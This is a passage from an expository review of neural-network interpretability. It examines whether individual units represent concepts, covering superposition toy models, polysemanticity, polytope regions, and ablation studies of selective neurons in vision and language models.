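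The most recent comparison had a similar result. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, returned to AlexNet and compared its most important neurons with its most important principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activity varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers think a good explanation should be both understandable and complete, meaning that it accurately reflects what the network does. The components scored better than the neurons on two numerical measures of completeness, and participants in a user study found them significantly easier to interpret. A fairly small number of components also covered much of the variation in the layer's activity.

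This is compatible with the rotation test, since units can do better than random directions and still do worse than directions chosen to fit the data. The ranking is tentative because the studies used different layers, training data and measures. Dey and colleagues also limit their advice to networks like AlexNet. But the ranking still counts against the assumption about location, because units weren't the best place to look even in AlexNet, where they had clearly done better than random directions.

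### How much of the meaning the observer supplies

All of this depends at some point on a person seeing a pattern, or on a score designed to imitate a person's judgment. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a vivid picture can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the unit faithfully. They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron responds to images of random noise, such as television static. A method that searches for the single best input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images the neuron responds to in practice.

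The starting point of the search can also affect the result. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, a 2016 paper, starts the search from the average of a group of similar photographs instead of from noise, and repeats it for each group. A researcher who ran the search only once could easily see just one of the things a unit responds to and name the unit after it. For some units, though, every starting point led to the same hybrid, such as a yellow dog merged with a bathtub, so the choice of starting point can't explain the mixture.

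Real examples can also mislead, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found by accident in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, which represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They looked for the sentences with the highest values for number 221. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were all about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people handling small objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set alone would have supported a different, confident label.

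To see how common this was, they showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. The top sentences therefore did resemble each other, but neurons were no more likely than random directions to show a pattern. On average, a neuron also showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

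Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the model's geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction itself represents nothing. The results also depended on the annotators, some of whom reported nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

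Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean entries of BERT's residual stream rather than neurons in an MLP layer, so there was little reason to expect them to match concepts. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether MLP neurons are meaningful, but strong evidence against trusting top examples from a single dataset. Some patterns did hold across datasets. For about 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word that they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose in all four datasets. Chance would produce such a trend in a single dataset for about 1.7% of pairs, and in all four far more rarely.

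The number of examples a researcher looks at can also change what a unit seems to respond to. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show mathematically that a sharp activation cut-off tends to fill the sample with images that only just pass it, so a slightly different cut-off can replace many of them. They propose giving every natural image a weight that grows smoothly with the activation. In a small simulation, slightly raising the target activation changed about 3.5% of the sample under the sharp cut-off and 1.9% under the smooth weighting.

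The question people are asked may affect the result most. Bau and colleagues found that people accepted a description for 76% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Gale and colleagues showed people synthesised images for units in the same layer of another AlexNet, trained on objects instead of scenes, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Only 4.3% of the units got a yes from at least 80% of the viewers. The second question was much stricter because it excluded shapes and textures and offered no phrase to agree with, so neither percentage is simply the share of units that are interpretable.

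### Controls

If a label describes something a unit has learned, it should fit better than the labels the same procedure gives to units in an untrained network, which have learned nothing. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, a 2023 paper, tested an automatic labelling method on untrained networks and got labels that mostly joined colours, such as "black or blue or grey". The method gave the same kind of label to the weaker activations of units in trained networks. Without the comparison to untrained networks, one might have concluded that those units detect colours.

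Random directions in a trained network are a harder comparison, because the network's activity has plenty of structure along every direction. If a unit is no easier to interpret than a random direction, studying it may still reveal something true about the layer, but there is no reason to attach the label to that unit in particular. Directions chosen to fit the data are an even harder comparison. To make it fair, researchers should choose the directions on one set of images and score them on another.

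Whoever writes the label should also do so before seeing the test inputs, and someone else should use it to predict the unit's response to them. The inputs should come from several sources and cover the whole range of activation, so that both missed cases and false alarms count. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does part of this for neurons that promote a particular next word. It takes each neuron's top examples from at least two collections of text but leaves lower activations for later work. Observers should also see some random sets of examples without knowing which sets are random. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, note that people are more likely to notice a change they expect, and they published their own readings of the images so that others could disagree.

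Morcos and Leavitt make a more basic request, that the hypothesis be falsifiable. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable but weak, because a few such neurons might exist by chance or do nothing. The strongest version in their paper predicts how much accuracy should fall if researchers silence units that respond to curves, and specifies in advance what result would instead favour directions spread over many units.

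The work on curve detectors comes closest to this standard. *Curve Detectors* reports curve detectors in every vision model the researchers had explored in detail. Few other units have been studied as closely, partly because of the cost. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running their test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000.

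## Superposition and distributed codes

Many researchers never expected each unit to stand for one thing, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars would not look odd to them. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Smolensky and others developed the idea of distributed representation for artificial networks, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents one thing and each unit helps represent many things.

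The term covers several different codes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates them with an example the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. Suppose neurons that are either on or off must represent 16 possible objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. Sixteen neurons could do this, one per object. Eight neurons could do it with one per colour and one per shape, so that a red triangle switches on "red" and "triangle". Four neurons are also enough, because they have 2⁴ = 16 on/off patterns, one for each object.

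The eight-neuron code is distributed because it builds each object out of independent features, which Olah calls composition. Each feature still has its own neuron, so a later neuron can respond to everything red through a single weight. The four-neuron code is distributed because it represents more items than it has neurons, which Olah calls superposition. It is compact, but for most colours, no weighted sum of its neurons picks out that colour, and it cannot represent two objects at once.

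The more a network uses one strategy, the less capacity it has for the other. Four switches can represent four features that occur in any combination, or 16 items that never occur together, but not 16 items that occur in any combination. In the intermediate case, where features occur together only rarely, most combinations go unused and a network can use them to represent extra features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) accordingly treats superposition as one type of distributed representation, not as a synonym for it.

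### Why a nonlinearity favours neurons

There is no reason to expect features to sit in single units in a purely linear part of a network, such as the residual stream. One can rotate the axes there without changing the outputs, so single units are interchangeable with mixtures of units. Since training adjusts the weights only to improve the outputs, it does not favor putting a feature on one axis over putting it halfway between two.

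A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom. Suppose the sums arriving at two neurons are 3 and −1. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the axes are first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the same point has coordinates 2.83 and 1.41. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) again. ReLU gives different results on different axes, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes.

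This makes the neurons a privileged basis, meaning there is reason to expect features to line up with them. If a neuron carries only "dog snout", its ReLU can cut off weak evidence for a snout without affecting anything else. If the neuron carries the sum of "dog snout" and "car wheel", the ReLU can only cut off the sum, so strong evidence for a wheel can push weak evidence for a snout over the threshold.

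But a stronger pressure can outweigh the one that aligns features with single neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the nonlinearity in a language model's MLP layers only "somewhat" concentrates meaning in single neurons, and that many neurons are still polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues proposed that the opposing pressure comes from a shortage of neurons.

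### A network whose features are known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so nobody can compare the number of features with the number of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. One can think of them as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then recover the originals:

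h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The grid of weights W has one column for each feature, and the column Wᵢ is that feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own direction. The bias b is an adjustable constant added to each reading. Training then minimises the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs. In a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, for instance, a floppy-ear feature would have high importance.

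Without the ReLU at the end, such a network gains nothing by storing more than m features. Elhage and colleagues explain why by writing its loss approximately as

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the right-hand sum runs over pairs of different features. The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The right-hand sum grows whenever two directions overlap, because activity along one then leaks into the reading of the other. This leakage is called interference. There is room for only m directions at right angles to each other, and after that, representing another feature costs at least as much as it gains. The network therefore keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

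The ReLU changes how much error interference causes. When feature i is the only active one, at full strength, the squared error it causes in the reading of feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². If the two directions point away from each other, the interference is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it shrinks the correct readings too. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs on which several features are active together, and these inputs are rarer when features are sparser.

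The trained networks behaved accordingly. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was active 20% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 10%, it represented all five in directions that formed a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in five dimensions, and with 80 features in 20 dimensions, followed the same pattern.

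Which features share a dimension depends on their importance. In the smallest case, two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of one feature from a tenth to ten times that of the other, along with the sparsity of both. Depending on the combination, the model left that feature out, used the whole dimension for it, or represented the two features in opposite directions along the dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off in terms of limited capacity. Each feature takes up some fraction of a dimension, and the fractions can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

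### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a case small enough to check by hand. Three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Projecting any of these directions onto another gives −0.5. Suppose an active feature always has the value 1 and the bias is zero.

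- If only feature 1 is active, the layer's activity is (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and after the ReLU they are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.
- If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activity is (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and after the ReLU they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network has identified the right two features but reads each at half strength.
- If all three are active, their directions cancel. The activity is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is active, and no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

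How well this arrangement works depends on how often features are active together. Suppose the three features are active independently of one another. If each is active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of inputs (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). If each is active on half of inputs, two or more are active together on 50% of inputs.

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always read the third as zero. When each feature is active on 1% of inputs, this gives an average squared error of 0.01 per input, about 66 times the 0.00015 or so from sharing the two dimensions among all three features. At 50% activity, dropping a feature gives the smaller error, 0.50 compared with 0.56 for keeping all three. Sharing is therefore far better than dropping a feature when features are sparse, even though some inputs are read incorrectly.

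### The same experiment with neurons

The toy networks described so far have no privileged basis, so there is little point in asking what a single entry of h represents. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the middle layer too, so that h = ReLU(Wx). At each level of sparsity, they trained a thousand networks, each with five neurons to represent ten features of decreasing importance, and examined the one with the lowest loss.

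| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons hold |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features, each with its own neuron |
| 20% to 50% | Three features with their own neurons, and three more shared between two neurons |
| About 15% | Two features with their own neurons, and five shared among three neurons |
| About 12% | One feature with its own neuron, and six shared among four neurons |
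| 5% to 8% | Eight features shared among all five neurons |
| 4% or less | Ten features, each on a different pair of neurons |

The privileged basis aligned features with individual neurons when features were common, but this alignment gradually weakened as they became rare. Even then, each feature occupied a definite set of neurons rather than an arbitrary direction.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this network. It only has to copy its input, so the middle ReLU doesn't help, and training bypasses it where possible. They therefore trained another network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does require the ReLU. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With that method, the network's 40 neurons could handle 20 features, but it received 100 features.

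When features were active 30% of the time or more, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10% a few neurons were slightly mixed, and at 0.1% all were heavily mixed. In between, the neurons that represented the most important features tended to represent only one each, while others in the same layer represented many. Many neurons also had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mix of features. That would explain the AlexNet unit whose top photographs nearly all show monarch butterflies but which also fires, less strongly, for many other things.

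The absolute-value network suggests that a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them, but later work on small networks complicates this. Shi and colleagues recount how Braun and others trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and others then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into one another's target outputs, and that the advantage vanished once they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the clean version of the task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the rest. It shared neurons between features only when they penalised large errors more heavily, with each feature using five to seven neurons and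 each neuron handling ten to twelve features. Training can therefore lead a network to share neurons, but a shortage of neurons doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Suppose there are two features and two neurons, so each feature could have its own neuron, but the features' directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. When feature A is active, the neurons' values are 0.71 and 0.71, and when feature B is active, they are 0.71 and −0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic.

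But there is no superposition. The two directions are at right angles, so neither feature affects the reading of the other. When both are active, the neurons' values are 1.41 and 0, and reading along the two directions gives exactly 1 for each feature. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis, which is impossible in the 120-degree example because it has three features and only two axes.

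Superposition is one hypothesis to explain polysemanticity, the observation that some neurons respond to more than one feature. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons don't prove that a layer has more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without mentioning neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single method of reading can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. Without the recovery condition, features would count as in superposition even if they overlapped too much to be told apart.

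Rotation is the simplest rival explanation for mixed neurons, and it is most plausible where there is no privileged basis. Other explanations apply to ordinary neurons too. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, argues that neurons can end up mixed by accident even when there are plenty of them. Training starts from random weights. If some pressure favours putting each feature in a single neuron, the neuron that best matches a feature at the start tends to end up representing it. Sometimes the same neuron is the best match for two features and ends up representing both. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting out on the same neuron, so one would expect about eight such collisions despite there being 16 neurons for every feature. Training would undo some of these collisions, but it is less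 likely to do so when the two features rarely appear together, because sharing a neuron then does little harm.

Bereska and Gavves mention noise during training as another possible cause. Dropout, for example, rewards a network for keeping copies of a feature in several neurons, and those neurons may then also carry other features.

A neuron may seem to respond to a mixture of concepts only because of how the observer describes it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a language-model neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs may share a word. A neuron that fires for river banks and for savings banks could be responding to the word "bank". The observer may also lack the concept that unites the examples. Someone who had never thought of mammals as a group might list bats, whales and mice as three unrelated things.

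These explanations have different consequences for interpreting a network. If the features are rotated relative to the neurons, a suitable rotation will separate them. If two features share a neuron by accident, training from a different random start might have kept them apart. If the neuron represents a single concept that the observer lacks, nothing needs separating. Only under superposition does the layer have more features than dimensions, so no choice of axes can give each feature its own.

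### Regions instead of directions

All of this assumes that a feature is a direction, and that the distance along it shows how strongly the feature is present. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) question that assumption in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. If a feature's meaning depended only on direction, doubling all the activations in a layer should strengthen every feature without changing which ones are present. But in InceptionV1, scaling up a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar changed the network's classification to "cheetah".

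This can happen because of the nonlinearities. Suppose a neuron in a later layer fires only if its input exceeds 3. An input of 2 leaves it off, but doubling the activity in the earlier layer raises the input to 4 and switches it on. This changes the direction in the later layer even though the direction in the earlier layer stays the same.

Each ReLU neuron splits the space of possible activity along a flat boundary into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Many neurons together cut the space into a huge number of flat-sided regions, called polytopes. Within one polytope every neuron stays on or stays off, so the whole network acts as a single linear operation (plus a constant), and scaling a direction doesn't change its meaning. The same direction may mean something else across a boundary. Black and colleagues report that a direction with several meanings can pass through regions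 that each have only one, and that boundaries are denser where the meaning of the activity changes.

The polytope description is exactly correct for a ReLU network, unlike the simple picture of directions. It is also much harder to use, since the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues don't propose giving up directions, and they note that the cougar at least became another big cat. They suggest that a direction's label holds within a certain range of activity. Shi and colleagues mention further exceptions in language models, where some quantities vary along a curve and some concepts need several dimensions. Examining single units is an even worse way to find these features than to find ones that occupy a single direction.

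### Signs of superposition in large models

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in toy networks, but said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real ones. They had some indirect evidence that some of it does. The toy networks have more mixed neurons when features are rarer, and InceptionV1 has more mixed neurons in its later layers, where features are probably more specific and so rarer. In the toy networks, features that never occur together also tend to share a dimension, which could be why a unit that fires for cats also fires for cars and not for whiskers and fur. But several of the rival explanations could produce mixed neurons in the same places.

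Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for evidence of superposition in how language models' prediction errors shrink as the models get larger. If a model represented only its most common features and dropped the rest, how fast its error fell with size would depend on how common the dropped features were. If it represented all of them with overlapping directions, most of the error would come from interference. The average squared overlap between directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width should roughly halve this error, however common the features are. In four families of open models, the error due to width fell at close to this rate, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 where the theory predicts 1.

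That match is striking, but it concerns a special part of the model. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured how much the tokens' directions overlap in the language-model head, the final step that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. They point out that a model has to fit more than 50,000 tokens into a few thousand dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis doesn't cover the intermediate layers, where the neurons are.

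If a model computes with overlapping features, small amounts of interference should build up from layer to layer unless something removes them. To remove them, the model would have to treat its feature directions differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by adding small disturbances to the activity of language models and measuring how much the later activity changed.

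They summarised the response with a number p, which describes how the effects of a disturbance on different features combine. For p = 2, only the overall length of the disturbance counts, so a disturbance of length 1 along a single feature has the same effect as one spread equally over four features, with 0.5 on each. For p = 4, the first still counts as 1, but the second counts as (4 × 0.5⁴)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71. A value above 2 therefore means that the model suppresses small disturbances scattered over many features more than a large change in one. The value of p also matters for the number of features, because a response with p = 2 can't single out more directions than the residual stream has dimensions.

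The value of p was about 2 for random directions and principal components, and above 2 for directions that other methods had picked out as likely features. In a toy model with known features, p was also above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from them. This is better evidence than mixed neurons, because rotation or accidental collisions wouldn't obviously produce it. Still, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say only that their result is consistent with error correction for particular features. The result also concerns directions in the residual stream, so it doesn't show how features are spread over neurons.

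One prediction of the toy models has held only in part. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks became over three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, as superposition formed. This suggests that training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that it does when the task is hard for the size of the network, but that on easy tasks it can increase the network's effective number of features. The accuracy of that count depends on how well sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to undo superposition, recover the network's features.

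According to Shi and colleagues, no one has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in any trained model is due to superposition and how much to other causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and some researchers now argue that the field misread the original evidence for it. It would be surprising if large models avoided superposition altogether, given how many rare things they store information about and how many more features they can represent by sharing neurons. But that argument only concerns efficiency, and training doesn't always find the efficient arrangement, as shown by the small networks that dropped half their features.

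### Which assumption superposition threatens

If a layer represents more features than it has units, the assumption that each feature has its own unit can't hold for all of them. This follows from counting, so even a perfectly skilled researcher couldn't give every unit in such a layer a single correct label. This objection is more precise than the complaint that many units are hard to read, and it applies equally to any other set of the same number of axes.

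The superposition hypothesis assumes that networks have distinct features, so it gives no support to someone who doubts that they do. A layer can hold more features than dimensions only if there are features to count. In the toy networks, they exist by construction, since Elhage and colleagues wrote them into the data. In a trained network, the hypothesis also requires that the features have directions. So a critic can't consistently argue that networks have no distinct features and also that superposition hides them. If a layer's activity doesn't divide into features, polysemantic units need some other explanation.

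Superposition also doesn't imply that people could or couldn't understand the features. The features in the toy networks are just numbers with no meaning, and the theory works the same whether a direction stands for dogs, a texture nobody has noticed or something no human could grasp. Superposition weakens one argument that people can't understand the features, because a unit that makes no sense may represent several features that would each make sense alone. But it also makes the features harder to find in practice, since there may be far more features than units and no list of where they are.

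Tests of a neuron's role also become harder to interpret. In the toy network with ten features on five neurons, each feature is represented by a different pair of neurons, so every neuron helps represent four features. Removing one neuron would weaken all four, but each would still have its other neuron. Someone who had labelled the removed neuron after one of these features would see only a partial loss of that feature, along with damage to three others the label doesn't cover.

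## Whether a unit does the work of the concept it responds to

A unit can fire whenever the network is shown a dog and still contribute nothing to recognising one. Meta AI (2020) compares studying such a unit to studying a car's exhaust to find out what moves the car. The exhaust varies with the car's speed but doesn't turn the wheels. To find out whether a unit contributes, researchers have to intervene, as Freiesleben's functional-role test requires, usually by switching the unit off (ablation). Most of the classic experiments date from 2018 to 2020.

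### Are selective units the important ones?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most clearly to one class are the ones a network most needs. They scored each unit as

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for its favourite and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. One that fires for a single class scores 1. They then removed units one at a time from three networks, trained on handwritten digits, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, and on ImageNet.

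Selectivity hardly predicted the damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between them was 0.095, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods focused on highly selective units may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A class is one of the answers a network can give, whereas a label such as "wheel" or "snow" usually names something that many classes share.

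Part of the result may come from mixing layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that units generally become more selective towards the output, and Morcos and colleagues had found that removing units near the input does more harm. Pooling the layers can therefore make selectivity look unrelated to importance even if the more selective units within each layer matter more. When Amjad and colleagues removed increasingly large groups of units from one layer at a time, the more selective units mattered more, at least in networks that use ReLU. But mixing layers can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also checked the layers of their image networks separately and found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later ones.

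### The damage to each class

Removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

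Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates a unit's importance, since the largest of 365 changes will look big even if the disturbance is arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions from the same layer as a control, and the worst-hit classes lost less than when units were removed. They also used a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, based on how well the unit matched each labelled concept. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38.67% of the units. It was still wrong about most units, but it was right far too often for the concepts to be unrelated to what the units do.

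Dropout weakened this link. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer, the worst-class losses shrank sharply and the layer had far fewer interpretable units. Earlier, Bau and colleagues had found fewer object detectors when they trained AlexNet without dropout. AlexNet normally applies dropout only to later layers, so the two experiments changed different parts of the network and their results are compatible.

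Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from another scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to recognize a given class. For ski resorts, the top four units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5% (guessing would give 50%) but barely changed accuracy over all 365 classes. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was 77.7%.

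This is good evidence that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognize a class. It is weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct, because the researchers chose the units by how much removing them hurt performance and looked up the labels afterwards. They also measured the effect on recognizing ski resorts rather than snow, so a unit that detects bright slopes of any kind could have produced the same results.

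### Trees, doors and flaws in generated images

Researchers can check a label more directly in a network that makes pictures, by looking for the object in the output. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator, which learns to turn random numbers into images resembling its training photographs. Bau and colleagues studied one that draws churches. This time they chose units by label, taking the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that best matched the regions showing trees. Setting them to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

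Turning on 20 door units had the opposite effect. Doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited each building, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. So the door units can cause a door to appear, but their effect depends on the rest of the network.

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of a group of units on an object as the average amount of that object in the image with the units forced on, minus the amount with them forced off. In a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 units chosen for each kind of object erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. The researchers suspect that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs.

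The cleanest result in GAN Dissection concerns visible defects in generated images. The researchers looked at the images that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units that seemed linked to defects. A standard measure of how far generated images are from real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14 when they removed these units, but stayed at 43.17 when they removed 20 random ones. People had labelled the units before the test, the labels predicted the result, and the control ruled out the possibility that removing any 20 units would have the same effect.

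These are the strongest cases for the assumption about role, but they concern groups of units. Bau and colleagues report that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, and removing the 20 best tree units left nearly half the tree pixels in place. This is good evidence that the 20 units help draw trees, but the claim that a single unit draws trees would need a separate test.

### The sentiment neuron

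The best-known selective neuron in early language models strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative. It came from a network that Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews in 2017. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained a simple classifier to judge sentiment from the network's final activity. On one collection of film reviews, the classifier was right 91.76% of the time with all the neurons, 88.52% with the sentiment neuron alone and 91.87% with every neuron except that one. A random set of 100 neurons usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

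The experiment shows that the other neurons also hold plenty of information about sentiment. But Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal, and a new classifier can learn to use whatever information is left. Their results therefore don't show what the sentiment neuron does inside the language model, which was trained to predict the next character of a review.

### Training networks to have fewer selective units

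Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed what training rewards. They minimised

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them.

A network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet normally reached 51.6% accuracy with an average selectivity of 0.35. When the researchers lowered selectivity to 0.22, accuracy rose to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy returned to its original level. A CIFAR-10 network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy with selectivity close to zero. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, and at the highest setting the first network's accuracy fell to about 25%.

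The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units to other directions. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. The networks may therefore still have separated the classes near the output, along directions that no longer matched single units.

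The experiment shows that networks don't need class-selective units. It doesn't establish whether a particular unit contributes to a particular network's output, or how much units that respond to features shared by many classes matter. Meta AI draws a broader conclusion, that if networks without cat neurons can recognise cats perfectly well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. This doesn't follow for a network that has cat neurons, because it may still use them, just as right-handed people write with the right hand even though most could learn to write with the left.

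### Where a neuron's effect comes from

People usually label a neuron after the inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They removed the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and recorded how its accuracy and error changed on every test image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, whether the removal had helped or hurt.

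On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.52% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. An image in the top 0.2% has about seven times the effect of a typical image, but there are so few of them that most of the effect comes from other images. One channel responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, which a label based on its top images would miss.

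The total ignores the direction of each change, so many tiny and perhaps accidental effects can outweigh a few large ones. A 2026 experiment tested the importance of the weak activations more directly by removing only those.

Oikarinen and Weng also replaced a channel's real activations with values predicted from its label. To get these values, they used a separate model to estimate how likely each image was to show the labelled concept, then scaled the estimates. A score of 1 means that the classifier's error on each image stayed the same, and 0 means that the label did no better than a constant average value. Labels from existing methods scored about 0.02 at most, and descriptions that combined several weighted concepts reached 0.07. Mistakes by the separate model could account for some of the shortfall, but a label that fits a channel's top images is evidently still a very poor substitute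 for the channel.

### Idle or backed up

If removing a dog unit leaves dog recognition intact, the unit may contribute nothing, or other units may be able to do the same job. Suppose two lamps light a room and either is bright enough to read by. Someone who tested them by switching off one at a time would conclude that neither lamp helps. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that tests that remove one thing at a time miss causes that are each sufficient by themselves.

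Neurons in a network can back each other up. Amjad and colleagues found that removing several neurons together often does more damage than removing each one separately does in total. They report that *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found the same for many pairs of neurons. In a network that generates images of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a unit that usually fires when the image has a large window, but the network could often produce large windows while that unit was off.

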